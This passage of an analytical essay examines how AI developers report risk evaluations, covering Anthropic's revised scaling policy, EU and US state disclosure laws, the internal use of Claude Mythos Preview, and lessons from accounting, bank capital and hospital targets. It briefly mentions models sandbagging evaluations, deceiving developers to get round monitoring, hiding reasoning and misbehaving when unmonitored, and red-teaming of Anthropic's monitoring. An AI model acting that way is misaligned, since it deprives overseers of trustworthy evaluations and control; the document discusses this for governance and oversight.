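The incentive can reverse if the developer has to act unless it can show that a model is safe, as Anthropic had to under version 2 once a model qualified for full testing. If p starts at 0.2 and the company must act until it gets p below 0.1, it can avoid acting only by running a test, though it would still be tempted to choose an easy one.

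Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that version 3 drops the computing-power checkpoints that had helped to determine when Anthropic tested a model. Instead, Anthropic must update its risk assessment when it releases a new model, or within 30 days of realising that an internal model calls for an update. This rule gives staff less opportunity to put off writing the update, but it does not by itself determine how thoroughly they look for risks.

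Outsiders can do some of the checking. In March 2026, METR reported that a member of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and had found several new vulnerabilities. METR had also reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage by AI models in October 2025, under version 2 of the policy, so the policy's consequences did not stop the company from inviting some scrutiny. But sabotage was not yet one of the policy's risk categories, so Anthropic had less to lose from a bad finding about sabotage than from one about weapons.

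### The case for keeping the cost

Critics of version 3 reply that the commitments were supposed to hold even when keeping them was expensive. Mowshowitz writes that, to outsiders, the ASL levels mainly served to make Anthropic either do what it had agreed to do or admit that it hadn't. Outsiders have little reason to rely on a commitment that the company keeps only when it is convenient.

One commenter on Karnofsky's post compared the pause commitment to nuclear deterrence. Retaliating after an attack may do nothing but harm, yet a credible threat to retaliate can prevent the attack. Pausing may likewise look pointless once companies are racing, but a credible promise to pause might have kept the race from getting that far. The comparison is weaker than it looks because a company, unlike a country facing retaliation, may welcome its rival's response. Karnofsky believes some developers not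 far behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity.

The burden-of-proof argument is harder to answer. A commenter, aysja, recalled that Anthropic had refused in its first policy to treat other companies' dangerous models as an excuse for its own. Aysja argued that if nobody can measure the risk well, every developer is less able to act safely, and that Anthropic should not have responded by removing its red lines. A strict threshold such as 0.1 puts the burden of uncertainty on the developer, who creates the risk. A developer that weighs costs case by case can count its own lost revenue in c, while most of the harm in L would fall on people who have no say in the decision.

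Anthropic answers that c also includes a loss to everyone else, because if it fell behind, less careful companies would lead the field and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund largely accept this. But the size of that loss is very hard to estimate, and a company has an obvious interest in thinking it large. The rewrite removes some of the pressure to bias the estimate of danger, but it does so by giving more weight to an argument that is at least as easy to bias.

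Aysja also used Karnofsky's testimony to argue against the new policy. If a possible pause created pressure to misrepresent the risk, Aysja argued, outsiders should doubt that Anthropic can govern itself, yet Anthropic responded by promising less. Mowshowitz agrees that the experiment in self-government has failed, but he calls the failure graceful because Anthropic noticed it.

A candid estimate may also have no effect. Under version 3, Anthropic must judge risks against benefits in each Risk Report, but another commenter, whom Mowshowitz identifies as Yoav Tzfati, noticed that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer don't have to follow that judgement. Mowshowitz adds that a company that decides for itself whether it has made a strong argument for safety can always make one if the release matters enough. He concedes that reports are more likely to be honest and complete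 if they can't block anything.

Williams and Freund also expect the public to react less strongly to a Risk Report that calls the risk unacceptably high and justifies going ahead than it would have to a broken pause commitment. Breaking a commitment would have drawn heavy scrutiny to Anthropic, and possibly the attention of regulators. They still came to view the rewrite more favourably than they had at first, because they had never thought a pause likely and preferred honesty about constraints to a commitment that Anthropic wouldn't keep. The Centre for the Governance of AI published their analysis, but the views are their own.

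### Was the old commitment binding?

How much the change matters depends partly on whether readers had believed that Anthropic would pause if a model reached a threshold. Those who did gave more weight to a finding that a model was below it. Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, says its employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound it. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear", in an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces in a companion post. Hubinger has since said he was describing the policy's text, not predicting that it would never change. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should still answer for breaking a promise.

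Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic gave too strong an impression that it was bound, and he takes some responsibility for the change. But he says a voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies, and that METR's 2023 post introducing them already described an escape clause. He doesn't believe any leading developer would pause for long because of a policy like this, so he sees little harm in admitting it.

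He also thinks a pause would come at the wrong moment, because a company loses the ability to show that a risk is low long before anyone can show that it is high. More than nine months after Anthropic activated ASL-3, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk from biological and chemical weapons was high. He argues that a company that paused during that gap would look alarmist and help its competitors raise money and recruit. He leaves open that a pause could be right in other circumstances.

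Karnofsky cites Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks as evidence that a policy can work without a severe penalty. Because of the ASL-3 standard, researchers prioritised classifiers that block dangerous requests, and busy people across the company agreed to help. He thinks they did so mostly because the goal was public, leaders backed it, and missing it would have been embarrassing. He compares the new roadmap to aiming for a personal best, which he says will make a runner faster than aiming for a world record.

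The example is inconclusive because the model couldn't launch without the ASL-3 safeguards, so staff who wanted to ship it had a reason to finish them besides avoiding embarrassment. Missing the roadmap's goals doesn't block a launch, so those goals may produce less effort.

A developer could also attach a modest consequence to a finding. Williams and Freund suggest requiring the board's approval before Anthropic deploys a model above a certain capability level, or setting a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. Staff would have little reason to bias an estimate to avoid seeking the board's approval, but the developer would still have to act on the finding.

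If the consequence has to be severe, someone unaffected by it could make the judgement. Version 3.0 requires an outside review only when a model is extremely capable and Anthropic has heavily redacted the report, though the company has begun arranging reviews before they are required. Karnofsky says suitable reviewers are hard to find, partly because Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the kinds of nonprofit that might do the work. A reviewer hoping for such donations would have a reason to judge the company leniently.

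## When and to whom must developers report their results?

Developers of the most advanced models must give EU officials their most detailed report when a model goes on the market. The public gets a summary, and US state officials get confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. Most of these duties apply only at release, by which time employees may have used the model for weeks, as Anthropic's did with Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. Developers can face penalties for misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it is not yet clear whether the penalties have changed what they write.

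### What each law requires

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", and a Code of Practice sets out one way to meet them. The European Commission says the Code's safety chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. Signing the Code is voluntary. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may show in other ways that they comply with the Act. The Commission's powers to enforce the Act, which include recalling models, took effect on August 2, 2026.

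A company that signs the Code agrees to write a Model Report. Under the *Safety & Security Chapter*, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, the company must give the EU's AI Office access to this report by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The company can take up to 15 more business days if it gives the Office an interim report and the Office believes it is acting in good faith. The company must update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

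California's SB 53 came into force on January 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The law, which AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card that includes this information meets the requirement.

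Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' required transparency reports as identical. Under the New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, however, a developer needs a state office's agreement to use a schedule other than every three months.

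The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), in the version the state Senate passed, also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted versions of the documents the developer has published, then reports on the developer's internal controls and whether it has substantially complied with the law.

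| Rules | What officials receive | What the public receives | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Full Model Report | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | By market launch, then at least every six months for the most capable models |
| SB 53 | Summaries of internal-use risk assessments | Transparency report on each new model | Summaries every three months or on the developer's own schedule; public report by release |
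| RAISE Act | As under SB 53 | As under SB 53 | As under SB 53, but the state must agree to any other schedule |
| SB 315 (Senate version) | Internal-use summaries and a redacted audit report | Transparency report and redacted audit report | Audit every year; publication within 30 days of the developer receiving it |

On September 29, 2026, six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary, so it adds no legal duty to report.

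### Two versions of the same evaluation

The EU's Model Report includes much of what critics found missing from the public reports of 2025. Under the Code, the company gives the AI Office all the evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks. It also explains how it ran and scored each test, how it elicited the model's abilities, and how the scores compare with human scores. For each relevant evaluation, it supplies at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs, more than the single example question Reed and colleagues had wanted.

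The company must also justify going ahead, describe how it made that decision, and name the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. The STREAM checklist includes something similar. A company that signs the Code therefore has to work out what would change its decision, even if it tells only the AI Office.

The public version can be much less detailed. Companies publish a summary only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. It contains "high-level descriptions" of the results and safeguards, and companies may remove sensitive commercial information. The summary may not help an outside researcher repeat a test.

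A detailed report is also of little use if officials lack the time or skill to examine it. When the Commission published the Code in July 2025, the experts who had led drafting of its safety chapter warned that the AI Office needed many more technical staff. They backed a proposal to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 people.

SB 53, by contrast, doesn't require developers to give California's officials a fuller account of a released model than the transparency report everyone can read. The confidential summaries that developers send the state cover internal use, and the law exempts them from public records requests. So the public may never learn what a company told the state about its employees' use of a model, even if the company published a long system card when it released that model.

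If a developer redacts something from a document it publishes under SB 53, it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. But the law asks for summaries, so a developer that shortens ten pages of results to one paragraph hasn't obviously redacted anything and may not have to tell readers what it left out.

The duty to publish also covers less than the largest developers' system cards already do. It covers catastrophic risk and basic facts such as the model's languages and intended uses. It doesn't require scores for coding, factual errors or refusals of ordinary harmful requests. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, which might still be lawful today, depending on how much computing power the model's training took and whether it counted as new or "substantially modified". Each large developer explains in its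 published framework how it decides when a modification is substantial.

### When a developer must act on its assessment

The EU Code goes furthest in linking an assessment to a decision. A company may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, or soon won't be, it must make them acceptable before it proceeds, for example by adding safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model. It must then assess the risks again.

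The company writes its own criteria for what is acceptable, but the Code limits how vague they can be. For the main categories of risk, such as weapons and cyberattacks, the company must set measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must also allow a safety margin for weaknesses in its tests, such as poor elicitation. The AI Office sees the criteria and the company's reasons for them. A release committee can still use judgement, but it has to explain how that judgement fits the criteria the company has already given the AI Office.

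California and New York require large developers to follow their own published frameworks. These must cover how developers respond to assessments and review safeguards before they release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The state can penalise a developer that breaks a commitment in its framework. But neither law sets a minimum standard for the framework, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026).

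This gives companies a reason to commit to less. A company risks a penalty if it writes "we will pause if a model crosses this threshold" and then doesn't pause, but it could hardly violate a commitment that says only "we will consider further measures." A company can also change its framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. OpenAI keeps its Frontier Governance Framework separate from its older Preparedness Framework, and a state might find it harder to enforce a promise that appears only in the older document.

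Under the Senate's version of SB 315, an auditor would check whether a company had followed its framework. The audit could reveal that a safety review never took place or that managers ignored one. It would not show that a model was safe, because a company can comply fully with a weak framework.

The ban on financial interests also doesn't clearly cover Karnofsky's worry about reviewers who hope for donations from Anthropic's employees.

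### Liability for misleading statements

SB 53 forbids developers to make "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its own framework. The ban does not apply to statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so a company that sincerely believed an unreasonable reading of the evidence is not exempt.

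Legislators softened these rules before the bill passed. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the amendments included the good-faith exception and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. That maximum applies to each violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue. A large developer has, by definition, more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of that revenue. The RAISE Act allows up to $3 million for each later violation and also gives private individuals no right to sue. For a company this size, the publicity of a lawsuit would probably cost more than the fine.

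The ban covers only statements about catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. It would not normally cover a flattering score on a coding test or OpenAI's use of the 99.9% result for GPT-6 Astra on a set of puzzle games.

Even for catastrophic risk, the exception gives developers a lot of latitude in choosing their estimates. A developer that always chose the lowest estimate a careful assessor could defend would probably stay within the law, because each of its statements would count as reasonable. It would face much greater legal risk if it published a 5% probability of danger when its own staff had concluded it was 30%.

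To prove that, the attorney general would need to know what the staff had concluded. SB 53 helps by protecting employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a violation to the attorney general. Developers must also keep redacted material for five years, which could preserve some of the evidence.

SB 53 does not count a fall in the value of shares as damage to property, so shareholders' losses are not part of the harm it addresses. Investors have separate protections under federal law. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who buy shares sue if the registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, misstated or left out an important fact. They generally don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. For a misleading claim in a system card or blog post, they would usually have to rely on Rule 10b-5, which requires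 them to prove that the company knew the claim was misleading or was reckless about it.

Most conclusions about catastrophic risk are opinions. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement is not a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. But the opinion can still mislead investors if the company omits facts about how it reached that opinion. If Anthropic called a risk low in its filing and omitted an important test that suggested otherwise, a court could find the filing misleading even if the company's leaders believed what they wrote.

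Anthropic filed to sell shares in October 2026, and *The Business Times* had described OpenAI in August as heading for a listing too. This kind of liability therefore matters more than it did when both companies had only private investors, but it may mostly encourage them to add warnings. A company can protect itself by stating that its evaluations might miss a danger. Such a warning costs less than running better evaluations, and readers learn very little from it about any particular model.

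Neither the laws nor the legal commentary on them offers evidence that liability has changed what developers report. A comparison of reports from before and after January 2026, when SB 53 came into force, would be hard to interpret. Anthropic replaced its safety policy less than two months later, and Karnofsky expected that change to make its reports more candid. Models were also becoming more capable, which would lead an honest developer to report more danger under any law.

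### The case against tying reports to releases

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that a model's release is a bad time to require a report. Companies already rush to launch models. If they must finish a report first, managers will push to get it done on time even if its quality suffers, and safety researchers will spend their time meeting the deadline instead of doing more useful work.

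A deadline may affect what readers learn even when a company isn't preparing a general release. One small piece of evidence comes from Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who drafted some of the system card for Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos* quotes him as saying that his first drafts were blunter about how inadequate the company's current safety processes would be for a superintelligent AI, and that with more time he would have pushed for somewhat different wording. He still thought the card made the concern fairly clear. His remark is about the wording, not the tests, and it doesn't show who softened the text or why.

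Greenblatt's larger objection is that most of the risk probably comes from internal deployment. By the time a company releases a model, its employees have usually been using it for a while, and somebody could already have stolen it. Rules that apply at release may also lead people to act as though a model is safe until then. They also work poorly for models that a company never releases, whose results are already missing from the public record. Greenblatt thinks reports on these models would matter most if a company's internal systems were far ahead of its public ones, for instance by more than a year of progress at the 2025 rate.

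He would prefer a report every quarter or, failing that, a report within a fixed period after each release, such as a month. Quarterly reports could also be required to cover an unreleased model if it was clearly more capable than the public ones and employees had used it for longer than a set time. Because the report would not hold up a launch, staff would have less reason to rush it. Companies could delay publication for a few months to avoid giving away their plans.

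Greenblatt acknowledges that under this proposal a report can arrive after the risk it describes. If a company reports on March 31 and gives its staff a much more capable model on April 1, officials have to rely on results from an older model until the next report three months later. Greenblatt considers this acceptable if progress is fairly slow and continuous and the company's safeguards have a safety margin, ideally enough to cover any model the company has a reasonable chance of training in the next six months.

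Faster progress uses up that margin sooner. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. If so, a quarterly report now goes out of date about twice as fast. Greenblatt agrees that reports would have to become more frequent if AI greatly sped up AI research.

Requiring a report before internal use would close the gap, but Greenblatt opposes this for now. He expects that it would worsen the rush and that companies would resist disclosing unreleased models. The start of internal use would also be hard to define, since developers constantly train and modify new versions.

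### Six weeks with Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's employees had access to an early version of Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, according to Delaney and colleagues, who cite the model's system card. The company announced the model 42 days later, on April 7, but judged it too dangerous to offer to the public and gave access only to a small group of cybersecurity partners.

Delaney and colleagues report that Anthropic's card for the model describes a 24-hour review before internal deployment. The review included checks for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, in evaluations of dangerous capabilities. A review at this stage can still affect whether the company gives its staff access to the model.

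But a day is too short for an uplift trial like the one on a virology protocol in the system card, though it may be enough for automated tests. Anthropic therefore probably had much less evidence when it gave the model to its employees than when it published the card.

Long periods of internal use go back at least to GPT-4, which OpenAI used and tested internally for about six months before its launch. Delaney and colleagues think these periods have generally become shorter since then. But by 2026, a model could do more damage in six weeks than earlier models could, whether on its own or at the request of a dishonest employee.

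SB 53 was already in force, but it didn't require a public report on Mythos Preview during those six weeks. The duty to publish begins when a company makes a model available to a third party for use, and its own employees don't count. The company does have to send the state summaries of internal-use risks. If these are due every three months, a six-week period that starts on a random day has about a 46% chance (42 ÷ 91) of including a deadline. The summaries are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether California's officials knew about the model before April 7.

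Developers must report serious incidents faster. SB 53 gives them 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident", and the RAISE Act gives them 72 hours. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, but exclude behaviour in an evaluation designed to bring it out. A developer whose model deceives testers in such an evaluation may therefore wait until its next summary or system card to report it, but may have to tell the state within days if the model does the same to an employee during ordinary work.

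### One internal-use report for three sets of officials

Writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Delaney and colleagues propose a single report on internal use that would meet the requirements of California, New York and the EU. Several parts of their proposal go beyond what the laws require. They acknowledge that the EU rules apply less clearly to internal use than the American ones do.

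The report would be a safety case covering two dangers: harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative, and misuse by insiders. For each, the developer would present evidence on means, motive and opportunity. To assess a model's means, for example, the developer would test whether it has dangerous capabilities and whether it can hide its reasoning. To assess motive, the developer would test whether the model misbehaves when it appears to be unmonitored, and would also use records of actual misbehaviour. For opportunity, the developer would describe what the model can access and how well monitoring works.

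Much of this evidence comes from the company's daily operations. Suggested measures include the share of real engineering tasks that the model can solve in the company's own code, and how much computing power goes to experiments designed by AI rather than people. Managers could use the same information to decide how much freedom to give a model. For recorded misbehaviour, Delaney and colleagues want a low threshold for inclusion, so that early warning signs reach officials. But employees might record less misbehaviour if they know that every entry will go to a regulator.

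A developer would send an update within 14 days if an internal system posed a higher risk than any it had released and the previous safety case no longer held. The risk might be higher because the system was more capable, had fewer safeguards or was trained in a new way that made misalignment harder to rule out. The developer would also report every three months, in case many small changes had added up to a large one.

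If the 14 days had started when Anthropic's staff got access to Mythos Preview, the update would have been due by March 10, four weeks before the announcement. Officials would have learned about the model much earlier than from a report tied to its release, though possibly two weeks after employees began using it. The short deadline could also cause some of the rushing that Greenblatt worries about, but managers would have less reason to press for a poor report because a late one would not delay a launch.

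Officials would receive the details on insider threats in a confidential annex, because describing who has access and how the company monitors them could help a dishonest employee. The section on the model's own behaviour would suit a public summary better. In the full report, developers would give the strongest arguments against their own conclusions and explain why they had left out any recommended evidence. Officials could then tell whether the company had judged a missing test unnecessary or had just not mentioned it.

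The standard for acceptable risk is more questionable. Delaney and colleagues want the developer to argue that internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond what AI systems and other tools already available to the public pose. This keeps attention on what is new about the internal model. But as public models become more dangerous, a developer could use the same argument to justify a more dangerous internal model without improving its safeguards.

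## What happened in other fields that used one set of figures for both purposes?

One set of figures has served both outsiders and managers best when managers already relied on it and someone independent could check it. After a 1997 accounting rule made American companies publish the breakdown their own executives used, investors learned more about those companies. When regulators let German banks use their own risk models to determine how much capital they needed, the banks under-reported risk. English hospitals treated patients sooner once the government published waiting times and made managers' jobs depend on them, but some hospitals also misreported their figures. A safety case for a British military aircraft missed the danger that later killed 14 people. AI evaluations are newer and less standardised than most of these figures, and developers have little later data for checking their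 estimates of the worst dangers.

### Company accounts

Financial accounting informs shareholders, lenders and other outsiders about a company, while management accounting helps its managers make decisions. In *Relevance Lost* (1987), H. Thomas Johnson and Robert Kaplan argued that American companies had let financial accounting displace management accounting.

Management accounting is the older of the two, according to a summary of the book by Martin, an accounting professor. Textile mills, steel mills and railways developed it to judge how well each of their internal processes was working. Johnson and Kaplan thought progress had largely stopped by about 1925. After that, companies came to rely on product costs that accountants had calculated for valuing inventory in the published accounts.

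A cost figure can be good enough for the accounts and still lead to a bad decision. Suppose a factory makes 900 plain valves and 100 special ones, each needing an hour of labour. It has $100,000 of shared costs. The special valves cause $40,000 of this, mainly because workers have to reset machines to make them, and the plain valves cause the rest. An accountant who spreads the shared costs by labour hours assigns $100 to every valve. The total is correct, which may be all an auditor needs. But each special valve causes $400 of shared costs, and each plain one about $67. If a special valve brings in $250 after materials and wages, managers will think they make $150 on it when they lose $150.

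*Relevance Lost* is a history of selected companies, so it can't show how much better they would have done with separate records. Keeping two sets of costs was also expensive before computers were cheap. In a later article, summarised by Management And Accounting Web, Johnson blamed the way managers had used the figures. He said top managers began in the 1960s to control operations with financial information that companies had previously used only for reporting.

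Like the $100 cost, an overall refusal rate can be correct in total and still hide the one language in which a model fails. But an AI developer can produce a breakdown much more easily than a 1930s factory could, because it already has the individual answers on file. The greater risk is that staff spend the weeks before a release on tests for the system card and have no time for the tests a release manager wants.

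### Publishing the executives' own breakdown

Accounting regulators later tried the opposite remedy. They made companies publish the figures managers already looked at, instead of letting the published figures shape what managers saw. The US Financial Accounting Standards Board did this in 1997 with a rule called SFAS 131. Under the previous rule, companies divided their results by industry, and many defined their industry so broadly that they reported only one segment.

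Under SFAS 131, a company reports on the parts of the business whose results its "chief operating decision maker", often the chief executive, regularly reviews when allocating money and judging performance. The company may combine similar parts, and it must reconcile the figures for these parts with its overall accounts. IFRS 8, an international standard that took the same approach, came into force in 2009.

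Berger and Hann (2003), in *The Impact of SFAS No. 131 on Information and Monitoring*, compared companies' segment reports for the same year under the old and new rules. They could do this because companies adopting SFAS No. 131 had to restate the previous year's segments. Companies reported more segments under the new rule. Analysts had already known some of the new information, but publishing it still changed what they and the market expected. Publishing it also revealed diversification that some companies had kept hidden.

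Companies could still hide information. *Discretionary Disclosure in Financial Reporting* (Bens, Berger and Monahan, 2011) compared published segments with confidential US census data on individual plants. Companies were more likely to fold a line of business into a larger segment when reporting it separately could help competitors. Those that reported several segments were also more likely to do so when separate reporting could expose problems to shareholders. When the International Accounting Standards Board reviewed IFRS 8 in 2013, companies were generally content with the standard, but investors were divided. Some liked seeing the business as managers saw it, while others suspected managers of arranging the segments to mask losses.

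Managers may also have behaved differently once their companies stopped publishing a figure. SFAS 131 no longer required most companies to report profits by region, and many stopped. Hope and Thomas (2008), in *Managerial Empire Building and Firm Disclosure*, found that these companies then expanded their foreign sales more, earned lower margins abroad and had lower market values than companies that kept reporting. The companies chose whether to stop, so those already planning unprofitable expansion may have been more likely to do so. But the result fits the idea that managers spend shareholders' money more carefully when shareholders can see the results.

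The equivalent of SFAS 131 for an AI developer would be to publish the results its release committee reviewed, in the form the committee saw them. That would answer much of the criticism of the 2025 reports, whose readers often couldn't tell which tests had mattered. It would also make companies harder to compare, as SFAS 131 did by letting each company use its own internal measure of profit.

Segment reporting has two protections that AI reporting lacks. An auditor can check that the segments add up to the company's total profit, but AI evaluations have no total that would reveal a missing one. Executives also can't run a large company for long without knowing which divisions make money. A release committee could more easily stop asking for an embarrassing test, leaving no result to publish.

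### Bank capital

A bank's capital is the money from its shareholders that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors do. Basel II, an international agreement from 2004, allowed banks to estimate the risk of their own loans if supervisors approved their models. A formula then converted each estimate into a capital requirement.

Under the agreement's standard assumptions about losses and the length of the loan, a bank needed about €92,000 of capital for a €1 million loan to a company if it estimated a 2% chance of default in the next year. Halving that estimate to 1% cut the requirement by about a fifth, to about €74,000. Most banks regard capital as expensive, so they had a reason to prefer low estimates.

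Basel II's safeguard against this became known as the "use test". A bank's estimates had to play "an essential role" in approving loans and managing risk, and a model built only to satisfy the regulator was unacceptable. The reasoning was that if loan officers set interest rates using the same estimate that determined capital, a bank that made the estimate too low would undercharge its riskiest borrowers and lose money. But a bank could still use different estimates internally if it documented the differences and persuaded its supervisor that they were reasonable.

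*The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) used data on individual loans to examine how the new approach worked in Germany. German banks moved their loans to the new approach in stages, so a bank could have some loans whose capital depended on its own models and, at the same time, others under the older standard approach, which relied much less on the bank's judgement. This allowed the researchers to compare the two groups.

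An earlier version of the study, which Behn and colleagues published through the European Central Bank, found that the banks underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. On 1,000 loans with a forecast default rate of 1%, that would mean 15 to 20 defaults instead of 10. Loans made under the model-based approach defaulted more often and lost more money, yet the banks assigned them significantly lower risk weights, the percentages that determine how much capital a bank must hold.

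These errors are less likely to have been honest mistakes because the banks under-reported more when they had more to gain from it, and they charged higher interest on the loans made under the model-based approach. The higher interest suggested to the researchers that the banks knew these loans were riskier. The financial crisis of 2008 surprised almost everyone and could have caused honest errors, but a recession should also have affected loans under the standard approach.

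If so, the use test had failed in its main purpose, because the banks were apparently lending on one estimate of the risk and reporting another. But the study did not isolate the effect of the test, so the gap might have been larger without it.

In a brief on their study, Behn and colleagues report that the banks' total credit risk had increased, contrary to the aim of the reform, and argue for simpler rules. One is a leverage ratio, which requires capital in proportion to a bank's total assets and exposures, regardless of their estimated risk. A bank can't lower this requirement by adjusting its model. But the rule also requires as much capital for a safe loan as for a risky one of the same size, which gives the bank some reason to choose the risky one. Regulators now use both leverage ratios and requirements based on estimated risk.

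An AI developer is in a similar position to these banks when it estimates how dangerous its model is and the estimate determines which safeguards it needs. Requiring the developer to use its published evaluations in its own decisions might help, but the German evidence suggests that it could formally comply while its leaders relied on something else. Outsiders would need to compare the published estimate with some other sign of what the company believed, as the economists did with interest rates. For a developer, that might be the access it gives its own staff or the amount it spends guarding the model.

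The banks had much less freedom than AI developers have. Regulators defined default, usually as a payment more than 90 days late, and approved each model before a bank could use it. AI developers mostly set their own thresholds and choose their own tests. A later review of this research by Behn and colleagues, *Model-Based Capital Regulation* (2025), adds that banks had less discretion when they were more distant from their supervisors. A company that chooses and pays its own evaluators has little distance from them.

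### Health care

Solberg, Mosser and McDonald (1997), in *The 3 Faces of Performance-Measurement*, drew on experience in Minnesota to distinguish measurement for improvement, accountability and research. A clinic trying to improve needs a few approximate measures that staff can collect quickly and discuss in private. Accountability requires measures precise enough for fair comparisons, and part of its purpose is to expose poor performers. Research needs still more care because a confounding factor could produce a false discovery. Solberg and colleagues warned that combining accountability or research with improvement could be counterproductive.

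Deciding whether to keep a change takes a smaller sample than comparing clinics. Suppose a clinic reviews 20 patient records before changing a procedure and finds correct treatment in 8. It reviews 20 more afterwards and finds correct treatment in 15. That is reason enough to keep the change, but 15 out of 20 is consistent with a true rate from about 53% to 89%, which is far too imprecise for ranking clinics. To know the rate to within 3 points, the clinic would need about 800 records, and if it had to collect that many every time, it would try fewer changes.

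The best-known attempt to force improvement through published figures was in England's National Health Service (NHS). *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes how, from 2001, the government gave each NHS organisation a star rating based on about 50 kinds of target. Managers with poor results could lose their jobs, and those with good results faced less inspection.

Reported waiting times fell sharply. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments. By April to June 2004, only 5.3% did, even though more people were using the departments. By March 2003, English hospitals reported almost nobody waiting more than a year for planned admission. The figure was 10% of waiting patients in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which used star ratings.

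*Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) tested whether the gains were real by comparing changes in England with changes in Scotland, using the hospital records of patients who had been treated. The English policy cut the average wait by 13 days and the wait at the 90th percentile by 55 days. English hospitals also admitted 11% more patients for planned treatment than they would have without the policy.

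The economists looked for signs that this had harmed other patients. They found no fall in emergency admissions and no evidence that hospitals were delaying urgent patients to treat those who had waited longest. On some measures, the quality of care in England improved. In another paper, *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (2008), they found an improvement relative to Scotland in both published and unpublished data, though its size differed between the two.

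Hospitals and ambulance services also gamed the targets. Ambulance services were supposed to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and inspectors found that a third of the services had "corrected" some response times to bring them under eight minutes. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours of entering the building. Others put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds. Auditors who made spot checks at 41 hospital trusts found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three.

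A major hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. According to its own records, 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. Propper and colleagues would not have detected this harm, because they measured quality mainly by death rates.

Bevan and Hood estimate from the available studies that between 7% and 33% of organisations gamed the targets. The range is wide because the government never systematically audited the figures, most of which came from the organisations it was judging. Bevan and Hood call this the "audit hole" and note that ministers may not have wanted to check the figures, since they also benefited from the reported success. In 2004–05, hospitals reported seeing 96% of emergency patients within four hours, but only 77% of patients surveyed said they were seen that quickly.

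Bevan and Hood suggest making gaming harder by keeping some details of the assessment secret until afterwards, setting up an independent body to audit data, and sending inspectors to talk to staff in person. An AI evaluator could similarly withhold its questions, though a developer may object that the test conditions were unfair to its model, as OpenAI did over ARC-AGI-3.

The English reform combined publication with threats to managers' jobs, so it can't show how much publication achieved alone. An experiment in Wisconsin better isolates the effect of publication. *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2003) compared hospitals whose results were published with hospitals that received their results privately and others that received no report. The hospitals in the public report did more to improve, particularly in areas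 where they had scored badly. This is good evidence that publication can make managers act on a figure they might otherwise ignore, at least when they know how to fix the problem it identifies.

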